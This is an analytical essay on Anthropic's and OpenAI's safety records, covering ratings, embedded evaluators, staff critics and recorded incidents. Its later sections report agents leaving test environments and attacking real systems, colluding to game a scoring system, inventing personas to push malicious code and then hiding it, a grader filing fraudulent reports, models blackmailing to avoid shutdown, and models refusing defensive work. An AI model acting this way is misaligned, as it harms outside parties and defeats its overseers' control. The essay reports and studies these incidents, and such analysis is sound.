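
The 3.1 figure measures effort. An agent could spend a day on an experiment that fails or that no human would have bothered to run, so research is not necessarily moving three or four times as fast. For the same month, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the company's rate of progress. Because that estimate measures progress rather than effort, it does not show that Anthropic is less automated.

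Anthropic instead estimates the share of AI research and development that AI leads under human supervision. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The increase is more informative than the exact level, which depends on which tasks the rating model classifies as AI-led.

Outside checks exist but reveal little to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for a company that wants slower progress, but it makes the best evidence of how fast AI is advancing the hardest to publish.

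### Losing the lead to rivals or China

The most common objection to one developer slowing down alone is that a less careful developer will take the lead. Amodei partly accepts this objection. In his November essay, he calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

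Amodei wants a US slowdown to provide one or two extra years, but he says the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If China did not slow down too, using the whole lead would provide one year at most. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China or on restrictions that slow Chinese developers, such as chip export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has such tools, and thinks its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

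Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take.

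The 虎嗅 commentary suggests how difficult such talks could be. It argues that a slowdown would affect the two sides unequally, because the country that is behind would never catch up. It also describes audits and mandatory standards as a way to write the leaders' commercial position into law. One commentary does not establish Chinese policy, but China would have little reason to sign a deal that preserved the current order.

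### Whether a company should set the pace

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI comes second to his commercial ambitions. He says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf wants the government to enforce existing law more aggressively instead of letting the industry design its own rules.

Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He asks for binding legislation, wants states to remain free to go further, and says that following the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. The last two positions would expose Anthropic to more control and legal risk, so they are hard to explain as self-interest. However, the 14-day wait and the training delay remain voluntary, so Anthropic can end either at any time.

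The suspicion that pacing serves Anthropic's interests was easier to defend in September, when the company was ahead commercially and a general slowdown, which it asked for, would have protected its position. In November it accepted a delay that its rivals had not matched, though it had a strong unreleased model.

The planned start in January will give outsiders more evidence about whether the delay depends on safety. Anthropic says it postponed the run to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, but it has not published a test for meeting that standard. If it published one and waited to start training until it passed, the delay would depend on safety. If training starts on the planned date with no explanation, outsiders will have little way to tell whether Anthropic delayed the run to meet the higher standard or the delay was an ordinary gap between training runs.

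## Judgements by raters, embedded evaluators and staff

Most outsiders cannot inspect a developer's training runs or attend its release decisions, so they rely on people who have studied the company's documents, worked inside it as evaluators, or been on its staff. Most published ratings put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, but the best-known one gives neither company a good grade.

### The AI Safety Index

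The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, so it has strong views, but it leaves the grading to an outside panel. The seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who helped develop the race model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

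The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

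| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score without information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.49 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.17 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.84 |
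| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.28 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.83 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.81 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.39 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |

Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI came first because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

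The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The index urges Anthropic to reverse its February change to its pausing commitment, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

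Anthropic's military work also drew criticism, including over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. When reporters pressed Amodei about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Anthropic gave up a contract to keep two limits on military use, but it may know little about how the military uses its system within those limits.

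The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June, so they do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's new monitoring, or Anthropic's listing and training delay.

### How far the ranking depends on disclosure

A company can raise its information-sharing grade by publishing more, without making its models any safer. The last column of the table shows what happens to the scores without that domain. The institute appears to round its grades down, so a B+ stands for anything from 3.3 to just under 3.7. Taking the middle of that range for Anthropic gives:

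(6 × 2.66 − 3.5) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.49

The other scores use the same method and are accurate to about 0.04. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to about 0.3, and no company clearly changes rank. OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted for much more than most other domains. The order is less stable in the lower half of the table, where Z.ai and Alibaba are too close to rank and xAI would be about level with both if the grades for current harms were left out.

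This calculation removes only the most obvious effect of disclosure. Reviewers can credit a company for testing its models only if it describes the tests, so a secretive company also loses marks for risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey.

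Two of the indicators are poor measures of safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Endorsement reflects a company's position on policy rather than how carefully it works.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the quality of published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic led OpenAI by only two points, and Meta came ahead of Google, whereas Google ranks well ahead of Meta in the index. The exact scores are out of date because all five companies have since published new or updated frameworks.

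In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards, judging only by what each company had disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

The security results show the weakness of this method. The companies had promised to protect their model weights from theft, yet the average score for that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A reader cannot use these scores to distinguish a company that neglected security from one that protected its weights well but said little about it, which is sensible when a detailed description could help a thief.

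Two ratings favour Anthropic and one favours OpenAI. The ratings are more consistent in placing both companies above most of their rivals for how much they disclose and promise. Only someone with access to a company's systems can check whether its disclosures are accurate.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do serious harm while its developer uses it internally, months before its release. The risk also depends on whether the developer's monitors cover every use of the model and on how staff respond to an alarm, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

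Apollo tests models for deception and sells its expertise as an evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument is still persuasive, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and no test of a finished product would have caught them.

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what an employee has. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. The companies have carried out these promises quite differently.

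### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and attack the models to find weaknesses.

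Accenture is a strange choice for an independent check. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture would therefore lose more than an evaluation contract if its relationship with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic will also pay for the work directly, although it says that a pooled fund or a government ought to pay. Its excuse is that neither exists yet.

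The October agreement with METR is stronger. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard better than Accenture does. It raises its own money, including commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, though AI companies have given it free access to models.

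Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biological-risk specialist SecureBio, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The credibility of Anthropic's programme therefore depends mostly on six people from one nonprofit, METR.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a defined task, which Mowshowitz (2026) details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

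| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication | Funding or support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessments | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR's own fundraising; model access from companies |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays directly |
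| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, data and records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | Tools and compute from OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, its transcripts and monitoring records | Independent, with possible redactions and delays | METR's own fundraising; model access from companies |
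| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Independent, with possible redactions and delays | Workspace from OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging a training run | The internal workings of models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Resembles contract work, in Mowshowitz's view |

OpenAI brought in more organisations than Anthropic and gave them more specific questions. Apollo, for example, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their controls and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. Narrow questions like these are easier to answer in four months than a general one about whether a company is safe. Another advantage is that METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it examines.

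The disadvantage is that OpenAI helped choose where the evaluators would look. An employee can find a problem by accident in a conversation or message thread, but an evaluator with access to one set of records is much less likely to.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

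Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that a monitoring system was switched off for a week and that managers left this out of a safety report. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer as a contact, Apollo cannot discuss this with the engineer without OpenAI finding out. If the engineer is an approved contact, Apollo can listen, then either ask OpenAI to confirm the story or check OpenAI's monitoring records for the gap itself. If OpenAI refuses and the records are outside Apollo's scope, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this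 limits Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot tell the public what the engineer said. At Anthropic, METR's staff have a better chance of finding a similar gap themselves, because they can use many of the same tools as employees.

OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

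Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise. A company that has never hosted evaluators has good reason to begin with a limited pilot, especially since attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026. But security does not explain why OpenAI needs to know which employees are talking to an evaluator.

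### What the evaluators have found

In May, before its staff moved into Anthropic's offices, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too vaguely worded to support much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

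METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research enough to contribute to a catastrophe well before it fully automated the work.

That review is some of the best evidence that outside assessment can be useful. Readers of Anthropic's report would have seen a reassuring conclusion backed by a survey, and only someone with the underlying answers could have found the miscount. The review also suggests that an evaluator can publicly criticise Anthropic and still receive more access afterwards.

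In November, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This was a harder test of the new terms, since most of the best evidence was redacted. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

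Redactions with a narrow purpose can still remove most of the evidence for claims about how quickly a company's research is moving. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

Redactions mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that the four companies used internally. It stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. This may be harder to repeat with deeper access, because more of the evaluators' conclusions will depend on confidential information.

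The OpenAI pilots are too recent to have produced results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, so its findings could appear early in 2027. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and runs into the spring. METR has also examined both companies' monitoring systems and investigated the Hugging Face attack.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The essay dates from September, before Anthropic announced its terms, but the objection still applies under them.

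METR can publish a warning or leave, but it cannot compel an answer, delay a release or prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. American bank examiners, by contrast, can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. Obstructing an examination is a crime. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, so they cannot respond to a bad report by refusing to renew a contract.

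Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The field is small, and many people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked at a developer or know people who do. METR grew out of a research group that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and he is now a director of OpenAI's foundation. A larger profession with stricter rules would be better but does not exist yet.

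METR has one advantage over bank examiners, probably its most useful power, in that it can publish its conclusions while a company still has time to act on them. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, and the public learns what they said mainly after a bank has failed.

Legal powers also achieve little if officials are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had access and authority but had not forced the bank to fix its problems in time. Proposals to make embedded evaluation compulsory would therefore have to specify what happens after a bad finding, as well as who gets access.

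### Staff who speak out

Employees can see things that a well-placed evaluator may miss, such as which warnings managers ignore and how people talk when no outsider is present. Their public statements are harder to interpret, because employees choose whether to make them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. He warned that AI could cause human extinction. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was better placed than most critics to compare them, and he did not excuse either. His departure is stronger evidence of concern inside both companies than for ranking one above the other.

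Evan Hubinger reached a similarly alarming estimate and stayed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his personal view that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He had argued in a November 2025 essay that today's models are fairly well aligned because the hardest problems, such as supervising systems more capable than the people checking them, have not yet arrived. The two judgements are compatible because, on this view, good behaviour in current models is limited evidence about later ones.

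Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional and probably a financial interest in the company's success. That interest gives him a reason to defend Anthropic's current models but much less reason to announce a high chance of extinction, which makes this part of his statement more credible.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is important because the published ratings depend on documents like the ones he produced, and he had also seen the work behind them. But outsiders cannot tell from a general complaint about culture which statements to doubt.

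In October 2025, OpenAI said it had reduced the mental health risks of ChatGPT. Steven Adler, who used to lead the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued that it should publish regular figures so that people could see whether this was true. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes these figures without having to trust Adler. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions of the company's November evaluation programme unacceptable.

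### Who is free to criticise

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still at the company signed anonymously.

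Legal agreements have made it risky for staff to criticise some developers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included promises not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute says Meta still enforces such an agreement, and that this undermines a whistleblowing policy that looks reasonable on paper.

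The number of critics at each company is a poor measure of its safety. Staff may complain less in public because their company silences them, or more because it recruits people who worry about AI, as Anthropic does. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so even twenty public critics would be fewer than one in 250, and their opinions would be weak evidence of what the other employees think.

Letters from current staff avoid some of these problems. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits on military use that Anthropic was defending against the Pentagon. They sided with their employers' competitor at some risk to their careers. But people who sign letters are not a random sample either, and this letter was about military use, not the pace of AI development.

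Retention figures cover far more people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. This fits Amodei's claim that Anthropic has an advantage in recruiting. But people stay for money, colleagues and interesting work as well as safety, and rapid growth in a company's value gives employees a strong financial reason to stay. The figures also predate Anthropic's listing, which has made it easier for staff to sell shares and leave.

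### Whether careful people should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. His call challenges the reasoning behind Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a more careful frontier competitor.

Their reasoning is also the main reply to him. If careful people leave, the companies will keep building AI with staff who worry less, and managers will hear fewer objections. Someone has to do alignment research on the strongest models, and few people outside the companies can use those models freely. Jan Leike took a middle course in 2024 by resigning from OpenAI over its treatment of safety and continuing similar research at Anthropic.

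This reply works better for some employees than for others. A researcher who finds dangerous behaviour and can hold up a release may do more good by staying, but one whose warnings managers always override mainly lends the company credibility and may do more good at an evaluator or a regulator. The argument for staying is weaker still for someone who works on capabilities, since their work speeds up the race whatever their private views. Few outsiders can tell how often managers act on a warning, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a count.

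Staff have the most power when they act together and before they resign. In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back by threatening to leave. When one person resigns, the company loses an employee and gets some bad publicity, but if most of its researchers credibly threatened to leave, they could stop a training run. Employees at the leading American developers are not known to have made such a threat over the safety of a model.

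## Model tests and recorded incidents

Tests have not consistently shown that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behave differently, even if the companies follow different safety strategies. Two models from the same company have often differed as much as models from different companies. Incidents on real systems are better evidence of how quickly each company finds and admits a failure than of which company's models behave better.

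### Cross-company tests in 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested two Claude models. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could study the models themselves.

Neither company's models did clearly better overall. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, but worse than o3 at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered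 more but also got more wrong.

Anthropic ran two broader comparisons that year. In June it gave 16 models a fictional office job in which an executive planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. In October it tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, with an AI model as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic designed both tests, but its own best model did badly in June, so it had not simply picked tests that favored its models.

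### A British test of both companies' models

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally produced a comparison of the two companies. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

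| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Such actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 left the test in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. If both models were equally likely to leave the test and all runs were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance of Sol accounting for so few of the ten runs in which this happened.

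The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long campaign by a single Mythos 5 agent. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going out of bounds. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, the gap exaggerates the difference between the models. The test is fair evidence that Mythos 5 was the more dangerous model under these conditions, but it does not reliably show how much more dangerous it was.

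In the worst case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI replayed the scenario in an October follow-up. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often described the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

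Anthropic found a similar spread among its own models in an exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The gap is so wide that it makes little sense to speak of a typical Anthropic model. In an AISI test of only Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

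### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

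Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring system. About 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public, ran most or all of the rest.

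Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July, ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai after Anthropic's models refused much of the work because of their safety rules.

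On 26 August OpenAI published its own detailed account. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that OpenAI's training may have contributed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the company had hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its main findings.

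Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and twice invited them back when they needed more data. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Their terms were still narrow. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could redact any confidential information except the general scope and terms of the work. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not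 confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

### Cases that OpenAI found late or kept back

On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers. They counted roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The activity went back to mid-May.

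OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to cases it had already shared. That is a poor reason, since outsiders learn from a second similar case that the first was not isolated. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described.

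OpenAI changed its practice on 16 September, when it published rules for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

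Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most had happened in May or June and came to light months later. The four most recently added incidents all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It classed two of the four as critical.

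In one of the critical cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The agent questioned several times whether this was ethical but went ahead. The AI model that graded its work marked some of the answers wrong and others right, so the training process did not reliably discourage the behaviour. In the October case, the grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

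These reports are unusually frank. They quote the agents' reasoning and disclose faults in OpenAI's grading, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI credit for pausing internal use of a misaligned model while it built new safeguards, and for describing the problem in detail.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

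| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
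| 23–24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. For up to 54 of those days it did not know about the breach, which is a failure of monitoring. It then waited at least another 29 days, a delay within its control. It also sent the news to a general inbox, although an AI company's agent breaking into a national health system was plainly a matter for senior officials. The government took another nine days to pass the message along.

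The damage seems to have been slight. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he complained to Altman about the late disclosure, and three other government systems may have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

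### Anthropic's own break-ins

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access.

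In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

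Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation, but the company later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

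Anthropic's first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, when it was collecting transcripts for METR and found a set it had overlooked. The discovery took about seven months, much longer than OpenAI took to discover the Medicare incident. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

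Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given the Hugging Face investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. But OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators access sooner, while its own inquiry was still under way.

### How the responses compare

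| Incident | First public account | Outside investigation | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Of OpenAI's role: OpenAI, 21 July | METR and Redwood, six days on site | No live internet for models in training or tests; monitoring of all such activity |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers, 4 September | The same researchers, from the wiki's edit history | OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment |
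| Medicare | Australian government, 23–24 September | Australian agencies | A government taskforce and review |
| Claude break-ins | Anthropic, 30 July; the fourth case later | METR, eight weeks or more | Monitors that block actions as they happen; new tests before release; stricter rules for test partners |
| UK test | AISI, 4 August | AISI, with METR to review | Tighter internet controls and live monitoring at AISI |

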